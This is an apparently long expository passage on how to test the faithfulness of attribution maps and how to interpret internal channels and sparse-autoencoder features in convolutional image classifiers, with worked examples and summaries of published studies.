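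In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) compared 12 existing removal methods with their own, WaFR. WaFR covers large squares of the image first, then divides those whose removal changes the score most. In one test, they joined four photographs of different classes and measured how much of the positive attribution fell in the correct quarter. In another, they used microscope slides up to 110,848 pixels across and measured how well each method ranked tumour patches above their surroundings.

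| Method | Share in the correct quarter | Tumour ranking | Time for one slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.25 | 0.51 | – |
| Occlusion | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.6 seconds |
| RISE | 0.28 | 0.61 | 10.7 hours |
| LIME | 0.63 | 0.74 | 1.8 hours |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.85 | 0.78 | 80 seconds |
| WaFR | 0.91 | 0.95 | 6.3 seconds |

RISE's score of 0.28 is probably due to its maps having no natural zero. A map with similar positive scores everywhere would get about 0.25 even if it ranked the pixels well. On photographs of industrial defects, where the measure depended only on ranking, RISE and WaFR both scored 0.96. Occlusion was fast on the slide because it used large patches and so needed only 50 runs.

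Patch size mattered most when the target was small. In artificial scenes, networks had to detect a checkerboard among other periodic patterns. When the scenes were 8,192 pixels wide, methods whose patches grew with the image located the checkerboard at most 7% of the time. WaFR located it at least 99.5% of the time with about 200 runs of the network. Occlusion with 8-pixel patches, the smallest size WaFR uses, would need more than a million runs.

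WaFR fills each gap with the average colours of small blocks of the image. On one set of defect photographs, this put 67% of the positive attribution inside the box around the defect, compared with 57% for constant grey. It also reduced the average number of runs in the search from 143 to 98.

Danese and colleagues acknowledge that WaFR can miss redundant evidence, because removing any one region may barely change the score. They tested it on scenes with up to 16 targets, and it found at least 95% of the targets. But the classifier in that test added up a separate contribution from each target, which the pooling unit does not do, so the result is little evidence of how well WaFR handles patterns whose elements can replace one another.

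## Checking whether an attribution map is faithful

Different methods can give very different maps of the same response, and the most convincing map may be wrong. An investigator needs to know whether a map depends on what the network learned, whether it marks the parts of the image the network used, and whether it helps people predict what the network will do. A map can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a map that traces every edge in a photograph may look sensible and overlap well with the object, yet stay the same whatever the network has learned.

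### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether maps depend on learning by destroying what a network had learned:

1. Make a map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random numbers.
3. Make a new map for the same image and measure its similarity to the first.
4. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain.

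They did this to Inception v3, a successor to InceptionV1, in 17 stages, and also tested small networks trained on images of digits (MNIST) and clothes (Fashion-MNIST). In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

Another test is to train a second network on the same images with shuffled labels. This network can memorise over 95% of the training labels, but on new images it does no better than guessing. If a map explains how images relate to their labels, it should differ between the two networks.

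Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, failed. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. With shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of the digit.

In the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, but the signs of the pixels' values were soon unrelated to the original ones. Both methods multiply by the input, which copies some of the image into the map regardless of the weights.

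Adebayo and colleagues also explain why a random network can produce a map that looks like the object. In a network with one 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions, a pixel's gradient depends only on which of the nine units covering it are active. In a uniform area, the same units are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the gradient changes because the set of active units changes, so the map marks edges even if the filter is random.

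### Disputes over similarity

The results depend on how the test measures similarity. An earlier version of the work had found that Integrated Gradients maps of digits stayed almost the same after randomisation, but it compared pixels by the rank of their absolute attributions. In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied that nearly 80% of a typical digit image is black, and with a black baseline those pixels get zero attribution in every network. They showed that two unrelated lists of positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 once the same half of their positions is set to zero.

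When they left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4. Multiplying the same image by two unrelated sets of random numbers gives two maps with a correlation of 0.42, so the image itself accounts for the remaining correlation. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0. Integrated Gradients values therefore do depend on the weights, but someone looking at an unsigned map might not notice. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found that methods that don't modify the gradient calculation are sensitive to randomisation.

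Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise another of the measures, structural similarity (SSIM). For each patch of two maps *A* and *B*, one of its factors is

(2σ*ₐᵦ* + *C*) / (σ*ₐ*² + σ*ᵦ*² + *C*)

where σ*ₐᵦ* is the covariance of the maps, σ*ₐ*² and σ*ᵦ*² are their variances, and *C* is a small constant. If both variances are 1, identical maps give 1 and unrelated noise gives almost 0. A method that ignored the network and produced fresh noise each time would get nearly the best possible score. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, which may account for some of their success in the test.

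Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so the map should leave the lake unmarked. In a ResNet-34, the skip connections carried so much of the signal past a randomised layer that the class scores remained correlated with the original ones. Randomising every layer avoids this problem, so guided backpropagation's failure at that stage is harder to dismiss. But it may also fail because the trained and randomised networks respond to the same object.

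### Planting the cause

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit. A trained network and a random one may both respond to it, in which case their maps will agree and both be correct. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks for which they knew what a correct map should show.

In one task, some of the digit images also contained a rectangle or an empty circle. One network learned to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit, both with 99% accuracy. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. A map that only traced edges would have been the same for both networks.

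In another experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 on pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, to name the one from a particular group of five classes. Both methods marked only the espresso for this network, but marked both photographs for a random network and for a copy without the extra training. Guided backpropagation can therefore reveal what a network has learned, at least when the alternatives are separate objects.

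Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by looking at examples and gave no scores. The espresso network was only about 77% accurate, so it may not always have relied on the intended photograph. Still, comparing two trained networks on the same image is a better control than comparing a trained network with a random one, because both have learned something and the investigator knows how their maps should differ.

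### Deleting and inserting pixels

To test whether a map marks what the network used, Petsiuk and colleagues replaced pixels with a constant colour in order of importance and plotted the class probability against the fraction removed. The deletion score is the area under this curve, so a lower score is better. The insertion score is the area under the curve produced by adding the pixels in the same order to a blurred copy of the image, and a higher score is better.

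*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes two simpler versions. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the response when only the top-ranked features are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those features are kept. The paper also warns that checking whether the shares add up to the response does not test a complete method, because such a method passes automatically.

Deletion and insertion scores can say more about the unit than about the map. On a full grid of nine identical elements, every order of removal gives the same curve. If we divide each response by the response to the full grid, the areas are:

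| Unit | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion into a blank grid (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Summing unit | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pooling unit | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The pooling unit responds fully as long as at least one element is present. Its map therefore looks almost worthless by deletion, because the response lasts until the last element is removed, and almost perfect by insertion, because the first element returned restores it. Scores are only comparable between maps of the same response to the same image, and the comparison should include a random order.

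The choice of fill can also change which method ranks first. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that deletion and insertion rankings are highly sensitive to it. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its results over black, the mean colour and blur, which reduces dependence on any one fill but could hide a change in ranking from one fill to another. Reporting the results for each fill separately would be more informative.

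Tests of this kind can also contradict randomisation tests. When Binder and colleagues replaced image patches with blurred copies, guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP predicted the effects much better than plain gradients, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. Yet guided backpropagation and LRP had done badly in the randomisation test.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Accuracy may fall after deletion only because the network has never seen such images. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour, which reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained from scratch on images altered this way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for classification was still there.

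Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore trains new networks:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the attribution method.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks on each altered set of training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The further it falls, the better the ranking.

Hooker and colleagues compared 18 variants of attribution methods on ImageNet and on collections of food and bird photographs. They included two controls that don't use the network, a random ranking and a simple edge filter. They made 540 altered datasets, including those for a companion test that kept the top pixels instead of removing them, and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs.

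Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than the random ranking, and usually did worse. SmoothGrad did not beat it either. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of the noisy gradients, did far better. These two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed more widely scattered pixels.

This may explain much of the result. A classifier can be fairly accurate with a random tenth of the pixels, so a method that leaves scattered pixels behind will score badly even if it has identified the right object. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. Its method scored slightly below Grad-CAM, but about the same once the researchers smoothed its maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also warns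 against ranking methods by ROAR alone and recommends reporting the total variation of the maps alongside the scores.

A more basic objection, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that the new networks are not the one the map describes. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the dataset's key features. Suppose a network recognises zebras only by their stripes, and a map correctly marks the stripes. Once the stripes are removed, a new network could learn to recognise zebras by their outline instead. Its accuracy would barely fall, so the correct map would get a poor score.

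Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. They also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 inputs, of which only four were informative. The worst possible ranking removed those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, which made this ranking look useful, but with retraining, accuracy stayed level, as it should, until 75% of the inputs had been removed.

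The ROAR paper acknowledges that when features are fully redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. This seriously limits ROAR on repeated patterns, where one stripe can stand in for another. ROAR also can't test a map of an internal unit, because the retrained network has no unit that reliably corresponds to the old one. It therefore gives only weak evidence about what a particular network used, though it is good evidence of how much class information a dataset loses when the top-ranked pixels are removed.

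### What complete shares cannot reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on what we can infer from the shares, even if the shares are exact. The limit applies to methods that are both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and the Shapley-value methods known as SHAP. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the response and the baseline response, or the average baseline response if there are many baselines. A method is linear if, when the response is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, each pixel gets the share it would get if its function were the whole response.

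One pixel is enough to see the problem. Suppose its brightness is 0.5, the baseline is black (0), and both of these units respond with 0 to black:

- Unit A's response rises steadily to 1 at white.
- Unit B's response climbs to 1 at a brightness of 0.25, then falls steadily to 0 at 0.75.

Both respond with 0.5 to the image, so any complete method gives the pixel a share of 0.5 in both. But brightening the pixel slightly raises A's response and lowers B's, so a feature can have a positive share even when more of it would lower the response. A pixel that affects the response can also have a share of 0. At a brightness of 0.75, B responds with 0, as it does to black, so the pixel's share is 0 even though darkening it would raise the response.

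The theorem concerns an investigator who sees only the shares and wants to choose between two descriptions of how the response changes as a pixel varies within some range around its present value. It makes two assumptions:

- The pixel can vary continuously, and the baseline includes values outside the range under study.
- The possible models include ones that follow either description within the range and consist of a few linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

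Under these assumptions, for any rule the investigator uses,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Suppose the rule is meant to detect when a model's response falls as a pixel brightens. Its sensitivity is its lowest rate of correct answers across all models whose response falls, and its specificity is its lowest rate across all models whose response rises. If its sensitivity is 90%, its specificity can be at most 10%. A rule that ignores the map and answers "falls" at random 90% of the time does just as well.

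The difficulty arises because completeness ties the shares to the network's response at the baseline, and a network can behave quite differently near the image than it does on the way to the baseline. The theorem is a worst-case result, like the one Geirhos and colleagues proved for feature visualisation. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found that for a simple family of random functions, *ax*ⁿ − *x*, the sign of the share was wrong between 25% and 50% of the time under suitable baselines.

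They then tested trained networks, including convolutional ones for digits, clothes and CIFAR-10. They varied single pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the attributions predicted two things: which direction of change would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that pixel. Integrated Gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing. On images, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did no better, so these experiments give no reason to prefer the simpler methods for photographs. Investigators usually interpret regions rather than single pixels. The theorem extends to groups of pixels, but the image experiments do not show how often real maps of regions mislead.

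It is a mistake to read a share as the effect of a change, though the theorem doesn't make the shares wrong as a division of the response. On the full grid, for instance, Integrated Gradients gives each element a share of 2/3, but removing one element lowers the summing unit's response by 1.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of correlated features, such as neighbouring stripes, can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Here "complete" describes the ranking rather than a sum of shares. The proof relies on there being equally good models that use the features differently, so the result matters most to someone who wants a ranking that holds across models.

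### Questions that direct tests can answer

An investigator can test the effect of a particular change by making it and running the network again. For example, two runs can show whether a unit responds less when the stripes shift by half a cycle, without any attribution. For a sufficiently small change to one pixel, the gradient gives the effect, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a rule based on the gradient can then reach 100% sensitivity and specificity.

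Larger ranges require more runs. If the response cannot change faster than a rate *L*, then trying *n* random values of one pixel within a range δ detects a change of size ε with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/*L*δ)ⁿ

For *L* = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. But the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels that can vary independently. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%. Varying one property of a pattern, such as its spacing or phase, takes far fewer runs than searching every combination of pixels.

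### Whether maps help people

Even an accurate map may mislead the person who reads it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) reports a test with 50 online workers, using networks trained on photographs with captions. The researchers had established that the networks relied much more on the photograph than on the caption. Workers looked at four images with their attribution maps and judged whether the network relied more on the photograph or the caption. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also very confident roughly as often when wrong as when right.

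The maps failed to convey which cue mattered more. Judging this is harder than locating a cue, because a caption's sharp letters can stand out on a map even if they contribute little in total. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that maps help with other tasks. A closer test of prediction would follow the design of the occlusion experiment on synthetic images and have people judge, with and without a map, which of two partly covered photographs activates a unit more.

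### Where the methods stand

No method does well on every test. The table summarises the results described above, with a dash where they give no verdict.

| Method | After randomisation | Predicting the effect of blurred patches | ROAR | Planted objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Weaker | No better than random | Correct |
| Guided backpropagation | Map barely changes | Stronger | No better than random | Correct |
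| Integrated Gradients | Signs change, outlines remain | Weaker | No better than random | – |
| LRP | Map changes too little | Stronger | – | – |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | – | Good on CIFAR-10 | – |
| VarGrad | – | – | Much better than random | – |

Newer benchmarks haven't settled how attribution methods rank. Grad-CAM and VarGrad tied on overlap with the object in Nishankar and colleagues' comparison. Danese and colleagues compared only removal methods, and their own, WaFR, came first. *Learn to Rank* reports that its method can match or beat methods that optimise a separate map for each image, but its ImageNet results are for vision transformers.

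*Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) tests attribution maps for networks that outline objects. It measures how far confidence in a region falls when the highest-ranked pixels are removed, and how much attribution lies outside the target. Combining gradients with evidence from altered images improved the score on the removal test. The measure of attribution outside the target has the same weakness as other overlap scores, because a network may rely on the background, and a faithful map would then show attribution there.

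Among these benchmarks, only Danese and colleagues' artificial scenes, which have checkerboard targets, clearly have a repeated pattern as the true cause. But a map that locates the checkerboard can't show whether the network needed the repetition or just one corner where black and white squares meet. To test whether a method can show this, a benchmark could train a network to distinguish evenly spaced stripes from the same stripes at irregular spacings. A good method would have to show that the response depends on the stripes' spacing, which a map with one value per pixel may be unable to do.

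### A checklist

| Check | Error it would catch |
|---|---|
| Randomise every layer and compare the maps with their signs kept | The map traces the image's edges regardless of what the network learned |
| Compare two networks trained to use different parts of the same images | The map marks the most conspicuous object whatever the task |
| Add up the shares, if the method is meant to be complete | The program has a fault or used too few integration steps |
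| Delete pixels in the map's order and in random order, with several fills | The ranking is no better than chance, or succeeds with only one fill |
| Remove and restore groups of similar elements | Elements that can replace one another look unimportant |
| Make the change of interest and run the network again | The investigator has misread a share as the effect of that change |
| Keep the elements but alter their number and spacing | The map locates a pattern but hides whether the unit needs repetition |
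| Ask people to predict new responses with and without the map | The map is accurate but readers draw the wrong conclusion |

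## Attribution to internal channels and learned features

A pixel attribution map can highlight the spots on a bird's breast without showing whether the network used their shape, colour or spacing. Attributing the response to channels in an earlier layer can distinguish these possibilities if the investigator knows what those channels detect.

### Contributions from the previous layer

A unit's value before the ReLU is a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer, plus a bias. Multiplying each activation by its weight therefore gives its exact contribution to that value. Suppose a unit takes input from three channels at one position:

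| Earlier channel | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small curves | 6 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Single lines | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Parallel lines | 5 | −0.4 | −2 |
| Bias | – | – | −0.5 |
| Value before the ReLU | – | – | 1.5 |

Small curves excite the unit most, and parallel lines inhibit it. Setting the parallel-line channel to zero would raise the value to 3.5. Doubling its activation would lower the value to −0.5, so the unit would output 0. The contributions of 3, 1 and −4 would still show that the parallel-line channel caused the zero output.

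These contributions are exact only relative to a baseline activation of zero. If the single-line channel has an activation of 4 in nearly every image, its contribution can't explain why the unit responds more to this image than to others. Subtracting each channel's dataset average from its activation would reduce that contribution to about 0.

It also helps to list the bias, particularly for a texture unit. On a full grid, the invented summing unit has nine contributions of 1 and a bias of −3. From the bias, a reader can work out that three elements would not activate the unit, which a map of nine equal shares does not show.

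### How the faint curves came to light

A study of InceptionV1's curve channels used these products to find out why particular crops of photographs activated 3b:379. For each crop, it multiplied the activations in the layer below, mixed3a, by the channel's weights and discarded the signs. It then synthesised a grey image that activated the mixed3a channels in proportion to the results. Discarding the signs meant that the image included features that had inhibited 3b:379 as well as those that had excited it.

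These are the images that revealed faint curves in crops the labeller had not classed as curves. They are good evidence that curve-related channels in mixed3a affected the response, but weaker evidence that the photographs contained curves, because mixed3a has its own curve detectors. An image synthesised to activate those detectors will contain curves even if noise in the photograph activated them. Covering the supposed curve and measuring 3b:379 again would be a more direct test.

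The products are also only approximate in this case. Most of the curve channels in mixed3b belong to a branch that uses 1 × 1 filters to squeeze many channels into a few, then applies 5 × 5 filters. Researchers often multiply the two sets of weights and treat them as one step, but Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Zoom In* that this ignores a ReLU in between. Suppose one of the squeezed channels receives 2 from a curve channel and −3 from a line channel. Its value is −1, which the ReLU sets to 0, so it contributes nothing. If the next weight is 2, the combined weights would instead attribute 4 to the curve channel and −6 to the line channel.

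### Crossing several layers

Channel numbers mean little to most readers, so in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) represented each channel in InceptionV1 by its synthesised image. They called the collection a semantic dictionary. For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, the strongest channels at one position might appear as pictures of a floppy ear, a snout and fur. They preferred pictures to words because the network has several floppy-ear detectors, which respond to ears of different length or droopiness.

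Researchers estimated how much each channel contributed to a class score by multiplying its activation at every position by the gradient of the score and adding the results. Readers interpret these contributions using an optimised image for each channel, so a misleading image can lead to a wrong explanation. For example, the image for channel 143 of mixed4a looks like a dog's head, so a reader could credit the head when the channel had responded to the texture of fur.

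Activation times gradient only approximates a channel's contribution to the class score, because the gradient describes a small change and features can interact in later layers. Suppose the score is the product of an ear channel with an activation of 2 and a snout channel with an activation of 3. The score is 6, but activation times gradient gives 6 to *each* channel. If the channels are instead added one at a time, whichever is added second gets all the credit. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* argues that this dependence on the order, or path, is not a concern between adjacent layers. For layers further apart, it reports no measurements, only the researchers' experience that attribution to the output was more consistent from high-level features than from pixels.

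They also changed how gradients pass through max pooling when they mapped contributions by position. They divided the gradient among the inputs in proportion to their activations, instead of sending all of it to the largest. This would help with the invented pooling unit. If one input is 1 and the other eight are 0.9, the largest gets 0.12 of the gradient and each of the others gets 0.11.

A photograph can activate hundreds of channels in one layer, so the researchers also used matrix factorisation to combine channels that were active in the same places into a handful of groups. These groups are easier to study, but they describe only one image, so the investigator has to compute new ones for each image.

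### Concept relevance propagation

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) produces a separate pixel map for each channel's part in a classification. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, as an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP):

1. Start with a class score and use LRP to divide it among the units of a chosen layer.
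2. Keep the relevance of one channel and set the relevance of every other channel in that layer to zero.
3. Continue down to the pixels.

At the chosen layer, the rule becomes

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ / *z*ⱼ) δⱼ*R*ⱼ

where δⱼ is 1 if unit *j* belongs to the chosen channel and 0 otherwise. If a fur channel has 6 of a dog score of 10 and an eye channel has 3, the fur map adds up to 6 and the eye map to 3, apart from any relevance that biases absorb.

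In a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker with a spotted breast, the ordinary LRP map mainly marked the head. Separate maps for individual channels placed a "red spot" channel and a "black eyes" channel on the head and two "dots" channels on the body. Achtibat and colleagues concluded that the dotted texture was the most relevant feature. However, they named the channels from example images and did not test whether the "dots" channels would respond just as well to a single dot.

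The same method can divide one channel's relevance among channels in lower layers. When VGG-16 classified an image of a bee-eater, a channel that Achtibat and colleagues labelled "animal on branch" passed relevance down to channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. If the relevance starts as the unit's own value and moves back only one layer, the basic LRP rule gives the same result as multiplying activation by weight. Over several layers, the shares also depend on which rule the investigator uses at each layer.

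Achtibat and colleagues chose their example images by relevance instead of activation, a method they call relevance maximisation. For some VGG-16 channels that responded to a watermark on a photograph of a safe, the images that activated the channels most suggested white strokes, while those in which the channels were most relevant showed written characters. Channel 361, one of these, also helped the network recognise whistles, mops and can openers whose photographs had similar watermarks. It picked out whiskers in images of pumas and threads in images of spiders' webs. When the researchers set the 20 most relevant channels to zero one after another, the network's confidence changed, but they judged that the network could recognise the safe without the watermark.

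Relevance maximisation is better at showing how the network uses a channel than what the channel detects. Images chosen because a channel contributed to the "dog" output will nearly all contain dogs, even if grass activates the channel just as strongly.

Channels with similar activations can also have different uses. In another VGG-16, four channels responded to buttons or keys in similar places. Two that preferred round buttons supported "remote control" and counted against "laptop", while one that preferred keyboard layouts did the reverse. Because a keyboard is a regular array, the keyboard channel may need several keys where the others need only one, but no one appears to have tested it on an image of a single key.

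To test whether the extra detail helps people, Achtibat and colleagues trained two networks, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the image. Each group of 25 people used a different explanation method to judge whether the border had affected a prediction. The CRP group correctly recognised an effect 89% of the time and correctly ruled one out 73% of the time. The figures were 75% and 53% for Grad-CAM, and 54% and 50% for Integrated Gradients. The Integrated Gradients group was the most confident, and the CRP group found the explanations the least clear. The CRP group also saw example images, so we cannot tell from this result how much of the benefit came from separating the maps.

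### Polysemantic units

Channel attribution is hard to interpret when a channel has several meanings. *Zoom In* gives the example of channel 55 in InceptionV1's mixed4e layer, a polysemantic unit that responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. The paper reports that the channel's synthesised images show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork, with no sign of a feature common to all three. If this channel contributes to a class score, we can't tell from the contribution alone whether a cat or a car was responsible. When one unit with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them covers 25 possible connections.

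Superposition is the usual explanation for polysemantic units. A layer can represent more features than it has channels if each feature is a direction that mixes several channels, and interference stays low as long as few features are present at once. But polysemantic units don't prove superposition, because a layer might have no more features than channels and still represent them along directions that don't line up with the channels. A unit can also look polysemantic because it responds to one texture on very different objects, like the mixed4a channel that responded to both dogs and a spoon, so it makes sense to test for texture selectivity before deciding that a unit has several unrelated meanings.

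*PURE* (2024) splits polysemantic units into purer features according to the circuits, or connected groups of units, that are relevant to their responses.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder instead looks for new directions across a whole layer. It has two parts. The encoder turns a list of activations *x* into a longer list of feature activations *z*, and the decoder uses these to reconstruct the original list:

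*z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *W*_d *z* + *b*_d

In a convolutional network, *x* usually contains the activations of all the channels at one position. Each column of *W*_d is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise

reconstruction error + λ × total feature activation

where λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this standard form, with the average feature activation in place of the total, to turn 768 activations for each image patch into 8,192 features.

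To see what the penalty does, suppose two channels have activations 3 and 4, and the available features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Activating the first two features by 3 and 4 reconstructs the input perfectly, with a total activation of 7. Activating only the third by 5 also reconstructs it perfectly, but with a total of 5, so its penalty is smaller. The penalty also lowers the third feature's activation. With squared error and λ = 1, the best activation is 4.5 instead of 5, which reconstructs the input as (2.7, 3.6).

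The training rewards short descriptions of the activations, but these descriptions need not match the features that the network uses. This preference for short descriptions can merge two things that usually occur together, such as a dog's nose and its eyes, into one feature.

The choice of λ can matter a great deal. In *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on a convolutional network that classifies images of human neurons by Parkinson's disease mutation. The table gives their results for 4,096 features.

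| λ | Average number of active features | Variance not reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 13.2 | 24% |
| 800 | 7.6 | 40% |
| 3,200 | 2.9 | 72% |

They used λ = 3,200 to interpret the features and found some that responded to separate structures, such as the nuclear envelope. A simple classifier reached 88.2% accuracy with these features, compared with 90.3% with the original channels, so the features kept most of the information that distinguished the mutations. However, the features omit most of the variation in the layer, and the omitted part could easily include a texture that did not help to distinguish the mutations.

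### The missing curve detectors

The known curve channels in mixed3b have gaps between their preferred orientations. One reason is that the layer also has "double curve" channels, which respond to curves at two very different orientations and don't belong to the curve channel family. Gorton trained a sparse autoencoder on the branch that contains most of the curve channels and looked for features that filled the gaps. The autoencoder had eight times as many features as the branch has channels.

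Radial tuning curves for drawn arcs confirmed the new features, showing peaks at orientations where no channel in the family had one. This is stronger evidence than a set of top photographs, because the known channels had already been characterised with the same kind of drawing. Gorton did not report repeating the corner test, so it is less clear that the new features respond to curvature itself.

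The autoencoder split one double-curve channel mainly into three features: a left curve, a right curve and another double curve. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was a fault of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties. As the penalty rose, the highest activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the two single-curve features increased. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but it also shows that the features found depend partly on the training settings.

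Other channels split in ways relevant to texture. The autoencoder divided a mixed3b channel that responded to boundaries with fur on one side into a general boundary feature and one specific to fur. A channel in an earlier layer, which previous researchers had been unable to categorise, split into features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and complex striped filters.

A direction can have a clear tuning curve even if the network doesn't use it. Suppose two neighbouring curve channels each respond with 1 at their own best orientation, 0 at the other's, and 0.7 halfway between. Their sum is 1 at either peak and 1.4 halfway, so an encoder that adds them and subtracts 1 creates a feature that responds only between the peaks. In a true gap, the known channels hardly respond and the signal has to come from other channels, so the encoder's weights can help to distinguish a true gap from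 a feature built out of known channels. To find out whether later layers use the feature, an investigator has to change it and measure the effect on those layers.

### Changing a feature and measuring the result

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, studied the next group of layers, mixed4a to mixed4e. The k-sparse autoencoders keep only the 32 largest feature activations at each position instead of using a sparsity penalty. Many features in the branches with 5 × 5 filters responded to animals, some only to animals facing left or right. To trace connections, Bozoukov removed the activations most closely related to a feature, found where the next layer changed most, and looked for the best-matching feature there. Because this method removes multiple activations at once, other features at the same position could have caused the change.

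Flovik edited a ResNet-18 more selectively, by shrinking the weights from channels that contribute to a feature:

new weight = old weight × max(0, 1 − α|*c*|)

where *c* is the channel's part in the feature's direction and α is the strength of the edit. With α = 1, a weight of 2 falls to 1 if *c* is 0.5, but only to 1.8 if *c* is 0.1. Suppressing a "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches almost to zero and barely affected the other classes. Suppressing a "tower" feature reduced accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, even though both kinds of photograph activated it. Activation alone would not have revealed that difference.

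These results show that the edited directions matter for classification, but they don't identify which visual property each direction represents. A feature that is active for nearly every church could represent spires, stonework or the sky behind the building. Flovik's autoencoder received activations that the network had averaged over all positions, so its features cannot show where the elements of a pattern were.

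Gu and colleagues tried to make the property visible by turning the altered activations back into a picture. Their experiments used vision transformers, not convolutional networks. They multiplied one feature's activation by a factor γ and added only the resulting change to the network's original activations:

new activations = old activations + (γ − 1) × *z* × feature direction

The autoencoder's reconstruction errors did not affect the result. A second network then generated an image from the altered activations. For one feature, comparing photographs with high and low activations did not show whether the feature responded to the tail's colour, its pose or flight. Strengthening the feature made the tail whiter in the generated image.

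Adding such pictures to the examples with high and low activations slightly raised a model's accuracy at predicting responses to bird photographs, from 73.0% to 74.8%. The edits were often unreliable. For features of individual patches, they changed the feature in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time, when chance would give about half. The image generator may also add details of its own, as a learned prior can in feature visualisation.

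Another approach is to build sparse features into the network from the start. *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (2025) does this in a convolutional network for images of galaxies. The approach avoids reconstruction errors, but the features explain only the new network, not an existing one such as InceptionV1.

### Learned features and repeated patterns

None of these studies measured how a learned feature in a convolutional network responds as the number, spacing or phase of repeated elements changes. Gorton's drawings contained single arcs. One of Flovik's features was active on the dimpled surface of a golf ball, but it was not tested on a single dimple. Its activity, like the names of the "dots" channels, therefore doesn't establish whether the feature responds to repetition or to individual elements. The closest evidence comes from Gu and colleagues'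 transformers, in which two features were active in nearly the same images and regions. Reconstructed pictures suggested that one represented the presence of a pattern and the other its density.

The way researchers train the autoencoders may make texture features harder to find. Gorton sampled positions with large activations more often, and Bozoukov used only the ten positions with the largest activations in each image. Both wanted to avoid spending computing time on backgrounds, where grass, gravel and water often appear. An autoencoder that receives one position at a time also can't learn about repetition that extends beyond the receptive fields of the layer's units.

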